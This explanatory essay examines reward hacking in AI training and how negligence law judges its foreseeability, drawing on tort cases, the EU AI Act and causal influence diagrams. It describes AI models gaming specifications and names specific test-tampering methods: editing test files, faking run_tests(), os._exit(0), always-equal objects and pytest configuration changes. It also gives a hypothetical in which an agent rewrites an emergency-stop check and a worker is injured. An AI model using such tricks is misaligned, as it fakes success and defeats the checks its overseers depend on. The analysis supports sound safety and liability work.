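# What AI developers can reasonably foresee about harmful strategies their training rewards

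## Training objectives, reward hacking and the idea of foreseeable harm

AI developers train their models partly by reward. They give a model tasks, score what it does, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This method is now central to training at the leading laboratories. Its well-known fault is that the behaviour that scores best may be one that nobody wanted. A coding model can learn to rewrite the tests meant to check its code, and a chatbot can learn to flatter its users because flattery gets good ratings. When such a strategy hurts someone, whether the developer should have foreseen it is both an engineering question and a legal one.

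### How reward shapes behaviour

The technical name for training by reward is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers adapting a model to their own work, describes it as a repeating cycle of three steps. First, the model produces several answers to the same prompt. Next, a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, gives each answer a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones become less likely.

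In that cycle, the developer supplies the tasks and the scoring but doesn't have to tell the model how to do the tasks. The model's behaviour develops from its own attempts. The training objective is the score that training increases. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as a single answer in a chat or a long session of commands on a computer.

The environment is everything the model encounters during a rollout: the task, the tools, the files and the grader. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, collected examples from 18 people who build or use environments. In a typical environment, the model gets a code repository with a bug and a set of tests that fail until the bug is fixed, and the grader runs the tests. Another environment is a replica of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates.

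A model learns from differences in reward between its attempts at a task, so it learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries. This means developers deliberately pick tasks on which honest work mostly fails at first, and on those tasks a shortcut can increase the reward most.

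### Specification gaming and the boat race

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its example is a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking is fairly hard, so the arm learned to flip the red block over instead, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward.

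The best-known case is an older one, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Most players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI acknowledges in the post that it had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games because it assumed the score would reflect finishing the race.

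The agent steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and drove in a large circle instead of finishing the race. It repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20% more on average than human players did, and more than any boat can score by completing the course in the normal way.

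The learning algorithm behind the Lego flip worked properly. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to know whether the algorithm works should be pleased with the result, because it found a very good way to increase its reward. They place the flip on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and proved pivotal in the game. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart, since the difference depends on what the designer wanted.

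Reward hacking is specification gaming by a model trained with rewards, in which the model earns the reward without doing the intended task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some researchers use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training, while others apply it to any exploit of a scoring rule, including by a finished model. The paper's own test is whether an action scores highly and is one that the developers or users did not intend, regardless of the model's state of mind. NIST, the US standards institute, took the same position in 2025 on models that cheat in evaluations, saying that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the behaviour violated the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood.

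### When a strategy is attractive

The loopholes that matter are those that training will push a model into. For that to happen, the model must be able to reach the strategy in training, and the strategy must score at least as well as the intended behaviour. An attractive strategy is one that meets both conditions.

Suppose a coding model is trained on bugs hard enough that honest attempts to fix them earn the reward 30% of the time. The model can also edit the test file so that the tests pass whatever the code does, which earns the reward 95% of the time. If it initially edits the tests in 2 of every 100 attempts, the 98 honest attempts earn about 29 rewards on average and the 2 edits earn 1.9. Each edit is still more than three times as likely to be reinforced as each honest attempt.

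Now take a deliberately crude training rule, under which each behaviour's share of the next round equals its share of the rewards in this one. If *p* is the share of attempts that edit the tests, then

*p*(next) = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*)).

Over four rounds, the share of edits rises from 2% to 6%, 17%, 39% and then 67%. Real algorithms take far smaller steps, and honest work usually improves during training, so these figures show the direction of change but not how many rounds it would take. A widely used type of algorithm compares each attempt with the average for its group, which is about 0.31 in the first round. Edits score far above that average, while honest attempts, counting both successes and failures, score very slightly below it on average.

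Neither percentage reflects whether editing the tests is wrong. The developer has to add that information to training, either with a grader that detects the edits or by preventing the model from writing to the test file. If locking the file means that attempted edits earn the reward 1% of the time, the same rule drives the share of edits towards zero.

The condition about reach also matters, because training can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs. OpenAI's guide gives the same reason for not training a model on a task where its success rate is zero. But failing to find a behaviour in a check doesn't show that it never occurs. A spot check of 100 attempts will miss a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts about nine times out of ten. Training samples far more attempts than that. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded more than 19.3 million rollouts over 325 training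 runs on small models, or nearly 60,000 per run. At that volume, the one-in-1,000 behaviour would occur dozens of times even before reinforcement made it more frequent.

Deng and colleagues also built environments with this structure on purpose. In one, the model had to solve programming problems of medium or high difficulty. It was told in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but it wasn't shown the function, and nothing stopped it from writing its own. A submission earned 0.5 for compiling, plus 3 if it passed either the real tests or the model's own version. Faking the test therefore earned the same reward as solving the problem, but was still attractive because writing a test that passes is much easier than solving a hard problem. The researchers saw policies that hacked very little at first discover the exploit and rapidly amplify it.

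### Loophole, class and exact steps

People who argue about whether a developer could have foreseen a hack are often answering different questions: whether the environment has some loophole, which class of strategy will exploit it, or which exact steps the model will take. A class here means all the strategies that exploit the same weakness, such as a grader the model can alter.

| Case | Loophole | Strategy class | Exact steps |
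|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Points come from targets, not from progress | Collect reappearing targets instead of racing | Circle one lagoon, hit three targets, time the laps |
| Lego stacking | Reward depends on the height of one face | Raise that face without stacking | Flip the red block over |
| Rewritten tests (Deng and colleagues) | The model can supply the checking function | Alter the grader | Write a particular `run_tests()` that passes bad code |
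| Visible examples (Deng and colleagues) | Passing the example tests shown in the prompt earns full reward | Fit the examples instead of solving the problem | Return the expected number for three grid sizes and 0 for all others |

The reward used in training very nearly always has some loophole, and a theorem supports this. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what the designer scores. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) such that the proxy is higher for one and the true reward is higher for the other. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to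 the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may assign any probabilities to actions, every proxy is hackable, except one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the useless case in which one of the two rewards is constant.

The theorem establishes that two such policies exist. It does not show whether training would ever move a model from the good one to the bad one, and for some restricted sets of policies, safe proxies do exist. The result still complicates blame, because if practically every training run has a loophole in principle, then "you should have known there was a loophole" is true of careful and careless developers alike.

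Requiring developers to foresee the exact steps has the opposite problem. If they are responsible only for steps they could have listed in advance, they will almost never be responsible for anything. Nobody would have listed the boat's strategy of hitting three targets in an isolated lagoon, for example, before it emerged in training.

Whether developers can foresee the class of behaviour varies from case to case. Someone who knew that CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets, that the targets reappear, and that finishing earns nothing extra could have worked out that circling might score higher than racing, though this is easier to say in hindsight. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offer some better evidence, because they defined in advance what would count as gaming in each of their eight test settings. In one, the model is a salesperson who is short of its quota on the last day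 of the quarter, and gaming means reaching the quota by logging an invalid sale. The researchers didn't need to predict whether the model would claim a colleague's sale or approve too big a discount. Every frontier model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

The researchers had planted the loopholes themselves, which is much easier than spotting one in an environment built for another purpose. But their results also link the behaviour to training. In four pairs of open models, the version given further reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its specifications 32% to 170% more often than the version it came from. The rise averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, possibly because so much of this training uses coding tasks.

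Asking about the class still leaves two difficulties. First, the class can be defined too broadly or too narrowly. "The model will cheat somehow" only claims that a loophole exists, while "the model will write a `run_tests()` that accepts a function returning 0" only lists steps. Describing the class by what it exploits avoids both extremes, though people can still disagree about the wording. Second, a developer can miss a whole class. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the false assumptions behind specification gaming often concern details that never occurred to the designer, such as the simulator bug that let a walking robot hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

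### Why learned strategies strain negligence law

Negligence is the branch of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, that deals with carelessness. According to Lawfare's account for AI developers, an injured person usually has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury. Throughout, it matters whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of this kind. The rationale, according to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), is that nobody can take precautions against a risk they are unaware of. Negligence matters here because it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

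A learned strategy fits this scheme badly because the developer doesn't choose it in the way a driver chooses to speed. When a model rewrites its tests, the developer chose the objective and the environment, and training produced the rewriting. Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI systems can act in ways their developers neither programmed nor could entirely foresee, which weakens the link between what a human intended and what the system did. Abungu expects both sides in court to exploit this gap, with plaintiffs describing the risk in general terms and defendants arguing that the particular chain of events was too novel for anyone to have predicted. In the terms used above, plaintiffs would argue about the class, or even the bare existence of a loophole, and defendants would argue about exact steps.

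Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 California statute that stops defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability, but the statute doesn't make every harm foreseeable. In replying to the defence, Abungu goes further and argues that the unpredictability comes from design choices, because developers trade interpretability and control for performance, so they should not be able to use it as a defence. That argument is contestable for AI in general, since no one has yet shown how to build a capable model whose behaviour is fully predictable. It is more persuasive for reward hacking, because in the coding example the developer picked bugs that honest work fixes only 30% of the time and left the test file open to editing.

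## Setting the standard: what a developer must be able to foresee

A foreseeability test has to specify how precisely to describe the harm, whose knowledge counts and as of what date, and how much care the risk calls for. Judges worked out most of the answers in cases about paraffin lamps, molten cyanide and coal barges. Those answers apply fairly well to trained models, but lawyers already disputed how to describe the harm in the old cases, and AI leaves more room for dispute.

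### Describing the danger

On 8 November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left a manhole open. A tent covered the hole, and lit paraffin lamps stood around it to warn traffic. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent and climbed down the hole to explore. After they climbed back out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it into the hole. Some of the paraffin escaped, vaporised and exploded, sending flames 30 feet into the air. The boy fell into the hole and suffered severe burns. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the lamp to explode.

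The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason, but in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) all five judges in the House of Lords found for him. Boys who got into the tent were likely to take a lamp, and a boy who dropped one might well burn himself, so burns were foreseeable even though the explosion wasn't. Lord Reid reasoned that it was no defence that a known source of danger had caused the accident in an unpredictable way. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion was too fine. The boy would presumably have had a claim if the lamp had set fire to his clothes, and it seemed wrong to deny him one because the lamp exploded instead.

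Nine months later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), on facts that sound similar. A factory heated metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C, and a workman accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men stepped closer to see where the cover had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted over the bystanders, including Doughty, who had come to give the foreman a message.

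Doughty's lawyer relied on *Hughes*. He argued that the factory knew a falling object could splash hot liquid onto people, and that the eruption was only a more dramatic way for the liquid to get out. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Experiments after the accident showed that above 500°C the cover's material gives off water, which turns to steam and throws the liquid out. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over 20 years without anyone suspecting this. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, had called the lamp's explosion in *Hughes* "but a variant of the foreseeable", yet he thought it quite unrealistic to describe the eruption as a variant of splashing.

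In both cases the injured person's lawyer described the danger broadly and the defence described it narrowly. *Remoteness of Damages*, a commentary on *Hughes*, reports that the Post Office's lawyer conceded that minor burns were foreseeable, but argued that a thirty-foot flame differed in kind from anything one might expect from a small naked flame. Neither side's description was false. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) calls foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" in practice, and adds that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

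One way to choose the description is to ask what precaution the known danger called for, and whether that precaution would have prevented the harm. Closing the manhole or posting a watchman would have protected the boy from both an ordinary lamp fire and the explosion. In *Doughty* the known danger was a splash, which would travel about a foot, so care meant not dropping things hard into the bath with people beside it. That precaution would not have prevented an eruption. Bolting the cover down would have prevented both, but Lord Justice Diplock held that letting it slip in without a harmful splash broke no duty. Neither court put the test quite this way, but it fits both results and ties the description to something a developer can act on.

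Suppose a company trains a coding agent on tasks where the agent can edit the tests, and training reinforces the editing. A factory later has the agent update the software of a packing machine. The update keeps failing a check on the emergency stop, so the agent rewrites the check, and the machine crushes a worker's hand. The worker's lawyer will argue that the agent was trained to alter checks and did so here, while the developer's lawyer will argue that nobody could have predicted this edit, in this factory, after this series of failures. On the reasoning in *Hughes*, the worker has the stronger argument, because locking the test files during training is the obvious precaution against this whole class of strategies and might well have prevented the injury.

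If the agent had instead done honest work, and its update had triggered a hardware fault that no one knew existed, the case would resemble *Doughty*. The developer would still have been careless about editable tests, but that carelessness would be irrelevant.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Those are British cases. Abungu explains that US courts consider foreseeability at up to three points in a negligence claim, and that the level of description can differ at each.

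A judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, and in most states foreseeability is part of that decision. Arizona, Wisconsin and a few other states have removed it, reasoning that foreseeability depends on facts and belongs with the jury. Abungu relies on a survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, which found that most courts ask whether the particular plaintiff's injury or risk was foreseeable, and only a handful consistently ask about a general range of harm. The disagreement over whether foreseeability belongs in the duty decision goes back at least to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a bystander some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty because harm to her wasn't reasonably predictable. The dissenting judge would have recognised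 a duty and left foreseeability to the jury, as part of proximate cause.

If the defendant owed a duty, a jury usually decides whether they breached it by failing to take reasonable care. Jurors weigh how likely an injury was, how severe it might be, and what precautions were available. They don't need to find that the exact injury was foreseeable. Abungu borrows an illustration from Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

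Proximate cause limits how far liability extends from a careless act. The jury asks whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk that made the act careless. A claim can fail here because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too unexpected, or the victim was outside the group the defendant put at risk.

In the packing machine case, the duty question is whether a developer of coding agents owes care to people who work near machines the agents program. On breach, jurors would ask whether the developer was careless to leave the tests editable, given what might follow. On proximate cause, they would ask whether a crushed hand is the kind of harm that made leaving the tests editable careless. A developer could lose on breach and still win on proximate cause, for example by persuading the jury that it had risked sending bad code to customers who would test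 it, not physically injuring strangers.

The stage also determines whether a jury hears the argument, because when a judge finds no duty, the case ends before any jury considers what the developer did.

### How broad a category should be enough?

Abungu's proposal targets that early exit. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an AI system's autonomy as a shield for the people behind it, because it obscures the foreseeability and intent on which liability usually depends. Abungu replies that developers choose the unpredictability by making what he calls abstraction choices. An engineer who specifies a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them has decided to leave everything else out of the problem. Reinforcement learning is one of his examples, because developers who specify only a reward choose not to specify how the model will handle every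 situation.

From this he concludes that courts should relax foreseeability at the duty stage, where it most obstructs plaintiffs. Oregon's courts already presume foreseeability, so he would change nothing there. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless policy reasons defeat it, and he would have them accept such reasons only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious national security concern. The biggest change would be in states such as New York, whose courts examine the particular facts. Judges there would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent the defendant developed. Jurors would still examine the facts of each case when deciding breach and proximate cause. The rule would not cover financial losses.

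Two other scholars also favour broad categories but apply them at a different point in the legal analysis. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil treats foreseeability as a question of proximate cause and would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Herbosch thinks existing law needs only targeted refinements. Writing about businesses that deploy AI, he points out that negligence already requires only a foreseeable category of harm, so the unpredictability of a system's individual outputs is less of an obstacle than many writers suppose.

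The objection to Abungu's categories is that "misalignment" excludes almost nothing. In ordinary use, the word covers any behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, and "malfunction" covers most of the rest. If injury through misalignment is always foreseeable, a judge learns nothing about the particular developer or model by finding it foreseeable.

Lord Justice Diplock made much the same objection in *Doughty*. The trial judge had reasoned that because everybody knew some substances explode in molten cyanide, the factory had to keep out anything that could explode, whether or not it had reason to suspect the danger. Diplock replied that this amounted to strict liability (liability without fault), since the explosion itself would prove that the factory had failed in its duty, however careful it had been. A plaintiff could similarly argue that because everybody knows training sometimes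 produces harmful strategies, an AI developer had to prevent every strategy that turned out to be harmful.

Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that general foreseeability helps to show that some duty exists but doesn't help a court divide fault between the parties. In the packing machine case, the factory let an agent change safety software, perhaps without review, and misalignment was foreseeable to both the factory and the developer.

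Abungu's answer to the worry about breadth is that owing a duty does not by itself make a developer liable, because the developer can still argue that it took reasonable care or that the harm was too remote. As a rule for which claims a judge should let proceed, this seems more sensible than the alternative, in which a developer can end a case by describing its own model's behaviour in enough detail. But it leaves the harder questions to the later stages, where a category as broad as "misalignment" is no use. Engineers can't check for misalignment in general, but they can check file permissions if they know that models alter graders they can write to.

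### Whose knowledge, and on what date

In negligence law, the reasonable person knows what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. For AI, that person is a professional. Herbosch writes that courts generally hold professionals to a high standard of care but have historically hesitated to do so with programmers. A reasonable developer of frontier models presumably knows the published failures in the field and the contents of its own training logs. A small firm that adapts someone else's model to sort invoices has fewer logs and less expertise, so it would be odd to expect it to know as much.

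Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that courts will more readily find serious misuse foreseeable when experts have warned of it and the companies themselves have acknowledged that it could happen. The same reasoning should apply to a developer that publishes a paper on reward hacking and then trains its next model in an environment with the flaw the paper describes.

Foreseeability also depends on what was known at the time. The factory in *Doughty* escaped liability because nobody knew, until experiments after the accident, that its covers could cause an eruption. A second factory that read the results and kept using the same covers could hardly have used the same defence. Similarly, a strategy can be unforeseeable one year and widely known the next, and judging the earlier developer by the later knowledge would be hindsight.

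The careless act and the injury were a minute or two apart in the bath case, but with a model they can be a year apart, and the developer makes several decisions in between. It designs the environment, starts the training run, reads the results or leaves them unread, releases the model, and decides whether to keep it in service after complaints. The standard should apply at each decision. If a developer had no reason to expect test editing when it built the environment but had seen hundreds of examples by the time it released the model, its earlier ignorance doesn't excuse the release.

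### How much care the risk demands

Almost anything is foreseeable if tiny probabilities count, so foreseeing a risk can't by itself oblige a developer to act. The best-known attempt to say when a foreseeable risk creates a duty to act is the US Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), which concerned a barge called the Anna C. In January 1944 the barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the man in charge of the barge had been away for 21 hours when it broke loose.

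Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so a developer can judge a precaution by comparing its cost with the expected loss it avoids. Suppose a planned training run carries a 5% chance of causing a $100 million loss, and a $2 million audit of the environment would cut that chance to 1%. The audit would avoid $4 million in expected loss, twice its cost, so a reasonable developer would pay for it. A second $2 million audit that cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% would avoid only $500,000, and on these figures the developer could decline it. Herbosch similarly argues that a developer can always do more testing, but at some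 stage the improvement no longer justifies the extra time, data and money.

*P* is hard to know. If the first audit cut the risk only from 5% to 4%, it would save $1 million and wouldn't be worth buying, and few developers could tell those two cases apart in advance. Hand decided the barge case without numbers, by looking at the conditions that raised the risk, which were a crowded harbour, short January days, and wartime haste in moving barges. He held that someone should have been aboard during the working hours of daylight. The corresponding conditions in training include a grader the model can write to, tasks that honest work rarely solves, and tools that reach outside the test environment. Developers can check for these without estimating a probability to the nearest percentage point.

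Large losses also change the answer. Cutting the chance of a $10 billion loss by a tenth of a percentage point saves $10 million in expectation, five times the cost of the $2 million audit. *L* includes losses to strangers, so the legal standard can require more care than the company's own financial incentive does. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company can't pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it no financial reason to guard against the part of a loss that exceeds its resources. A developer worth $1 billion that considers only its own money will count only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss.

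A developer may answer that no one else in the industry takes the precaution either. Hand addressed that argument fifteen years before the barge case, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed a safe anchorage in fair weather, ran into a gale off New Jersey and lost a barge each. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tows took shelter, at least three of them after receiving the morning forecast or something like it. The evening forecast was worse. The two tugs received neither forecast because their only radios, the masters' private sets, were out of order.

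Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had done what most others did, but Hand still held it liable. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common practice, but wrote that a whole trade may lag in adopting new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it protected against dangers that a tug's crew could learn of in no other way. The legal question was whether the tugs were seaworthy, not whether anyone was negligent, but Hand argued throughout in terms of prudence.

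So a laboratory that trains on unchecked environments can't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors do the same. Industry custom carries more weight against a developer that falls short of it, since courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Unlike many AI safety techniques, though, the radio was a finished product that worked. Hand's argument applies easily to write-protecting a test file, but it is much weaker for an experimental monitoring method with an unknown error rate.

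*The T.J. Hooper* also bears on knowledge. The tug masters didn't know that a gale was coming, but the owner was liable because the masters could have found out at little expense.

### The wording of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a foreseeability standard that applies before any harm occurs. Under the June 2024 text, providers of high-risk systems must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" that a system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it as intended. They must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For general-purpose models, the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects.

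A harmful strategy that a model learned in training would normally come under the rule on intended use, since the factory in the earlier example was using its coding agent for coding. But the Act doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable" itself, so the argument over broad and narrow descriptions is as unsettled in Europe as in the United States. The Act's other duties may matter more in practice. Herbosch notes that it requires logging and support for human oversight, and a developer that keeps proper logs will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know.

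### A test in five grades

The cases suggest a scale for how foreseeable a harmful strategy was. The version below synthesizes the material above, but no court has adopted it and none of the scholars discussed here proposed it.

| Grade | What was true when the developer made its decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observed | The developer had seen this class of strategy in its own models | Training logs show a model editing tests, and the developer releases it anyway |
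| 2. Documented | Others had publicly described the class in comparable settings | Published research describes models that edit tests in similar coding environments |
| 3. Derivable | A competent person could have worked out the class from the objective and the environment | A racing game gives points for targets that reappear and nothing extra for finishing |
| 4. Discoverable | A search at reasonable cost would have revealed the class | Two days of deliberate attempts to cheat a grader would expose a flaw in it |
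| 5. None of these | Nobody knew, and no affordable effort would have shown it | The cover in *Doughty*, before the experiments |

The scale grades the class of strategy, because grading the exact steps would put nearly every case in grade 5 and grading only the existence of a loophole would put nearly every case in grade 2. If several grades apply, the lowest number counts because it reflects the most direct warning. Each grade applies to one decision on one date, so the same strategy may be grade 4 when the developer designs the environment and grade 1 when it releases the model.

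Grade 3 is the easiest to abuse because almost any strategy looks derivable once someone has seen it. Whoever asserts grade 3 should therefore be able to set out the derivation using only what the developer had at the time. Grade 4 depends on the Hand formula, since how much searching is reasonable depends on the loss it might prevent. It is reasonable to expect almost any developer to spend two days of an engineer's time on a search. Six months of work by a specialist team might be reasonable before a run that could cause a billion-dollar loss, but would be clearly unreasonable for a model that sorts invoices.

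A low number doesn't settle whether the developer is liable. A developer may have watched its model flatter users in testing and reasonably judged that flattery would do little harm in a tool that names colour schemes. It may also have taken precautions that were adequate given everything it knew. And the strategy can be foreseeable when the injury isn't, so a court would still have to consider proximate cause in the packing machine case even if the developer had logged a thousand examples of test editing.

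In grade 5, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim. Doughty won £150 at trial but lost it on appeal, although Lord Pearce acknowledged that he had suffered "through no fault of his own". Lord Justice Harman said it might be desirable to make employers insure their workers against such accidents, but English law didn't do so. Herbosch argues on economic grounds that strict liability is probably the best rule for highly complex applications such as self-driving cars, where the people at risk can't judge or control the danger. Under that rule, the developer would pay regardless of what it could have foreseen, including in grade 5.

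## Deriving likely strategies from the objective and the environment

To call a strategy derivable (grade 3 on the scale), someone must actually derive it, and engineers can do much of that work on paper before training starts. Derivation is a good way to find weaknesses in a grader, but it predicts poorly how strongly training will favour exploiting each one, and it can miss a failure that occurs even though the grader works perfectly.

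### Tracing routes to reward

The procedure has four steps:

1. List everything the grader reads when it computes the score, including its own code and settings.
2. List everything the model can change during a rollout, and everything it can read.
3. Trace every route by which one of those changes can affect the score.
4. Mark the routes the designer didn't intend, and compare each with honest work for difficulty and reward.

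The coding model whose honest attempts succeed 30% of the time types commands into a copy of the repository. When it finishes, the grader runs the tests in that same copy and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass.

A complete list of what the grader reads includes more than the code and the test file. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, defines tampering with the tests to include changes to stored inputs, snapshots, expected outputs and the markers that make the runner skip a test. The model can also create files, so the list of what it can change extends beyond existing ones. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, lists among other forms of tampering adding a file called `sitecustomize.py`, which Python runs automatically when it starts, and setting `PYTEST_ADDOPTS`, which changes the test runner's options.

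| What the model does | How this affects the score | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | The tests run the code and pass | Yes |
| Writes code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs | The tests pass on those inputs | No |
| Edits the test file | A weaker test passes | No |
| Changes the runner's settings | The runner skips the failing test | No |
| Writes code that ends the test process early | The runner records no failure | No |

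The last step is to compare the routes. In the earlier example, editing the tests is the attractive strategy, but developers can't tell from the comparison how soon it will become dominant. Deng and colleagues found that even a model's initial rate of hacking isn't enough to predict this.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) formalises the tracing step. It represents the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect variables without forming a loop. One variable is the agent's decision and another is its utility, the quantity that training maximises. An arrow from *X* to *Y* means *X* can directly affect *Y*, and an arrow from *X* to the decision means the agent knows the value of *X* when it decides.

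One of their examples is an algorithm that chooses posts for a user to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to match the user's interests, not to manipulate the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get. In the diagram, the posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if influencing *X* is a means of getting utility. To define this exactly, suppose the agent makes its best decision, but *X* takes the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. Call the utility in this mixed case *U*(*X_d*). The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

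E[*U*(*X_d*)] ≠ E[*U*],

where both expectations take account of what the agent can observe. In the example, the user sees the posts the algorithm chose but has the opinions that some other posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the algorithm's influence on opinions matters to its score.

Nobody needs to calculate those expectations to use the idea. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it contains a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows pointing the same way, of the form

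decision → … → *X* → … → utility.

The user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path, but the user's original opinions don't, because the algorithm can't change them, even though it would benefit if they were different.

"Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one set of numbers that fits the arrows, but not necessarily for all of them. A variable can have an incoming arrow and hardly respond to it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore warn that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but not that it is present. A developer can still rule out a strategy if the arrows are right and there is no path, and can treat any path as a specific risk to investigate.

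The coding environment has two paths:

- commands → code → grader result → reward
- commands → test file → grader result → reward

In the diagram, the test file lies on a path from the model's commands to the reward, so the model may have an incentive to control the file. Making the file read-only removes the arrow from the commands to the file. The file still affects the result, and the model would still score higher with an easier test, but it can no longer make the test easier. This holds however capable the model is, as long as the arrow is really gone, which it isn't if the model can change its own file permissions.

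Read-only permission doesn't block the path through the code, and an agent can earn reward along that path without making an honest fix. The grader measures how the code behaves on the tested inputs, while the designer cares how it behaves on all inputs. A more careful diagram would have a separate variable for each, and only the behaviour on tested inputs would lead to the reward. Hiding the tests makes this gap harder to exploit, but may not close it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) distinguishes agents that open a file of test cases and copy the answers from agents that copy a worked example in the problem statement. The second group doesn't need to open any file.

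The simple diagram also lacks an arrow from the submitted code to the running tests. The code usually runs in the same process as the tests, so it can interfere with them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes three hacks that exploit this kind of access. In one, the solution calls `os._exit(0)`, which ends the process before any test checks anything. Another returns an object that compares as equal to whatever the test checks it against. The third adds a configuration file that turns failures into passes when the runner writes its report. None of them edits the test file, so a developer who drew only the two paths above would have locked the file and wrongly concluded that the grader was safe. To block these hacks, the developer could run the tests in a separate process, discard any configuration files the model submits, and compare plain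 output values instead of the model's own objects.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on knowing the causal relationships, although these often follow from the developer's design choices. They also note that the diagrams don't show which of two incentives is stronger, and that the results cover only one decision at a time, though choosing a whole policy can count as one decision.

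The criterion also doesn't cover side effects. Suppose a coding agent runs thousands of tests on a shared server and slows down a hospital's booking system. The booking system doesn't affect the reward, so the agent has no incentive to slow it down, but patients still can't book. To foresee that kind of harm, a developer has to go back to the list of what the model can change and consider the items that don't affect the reward.

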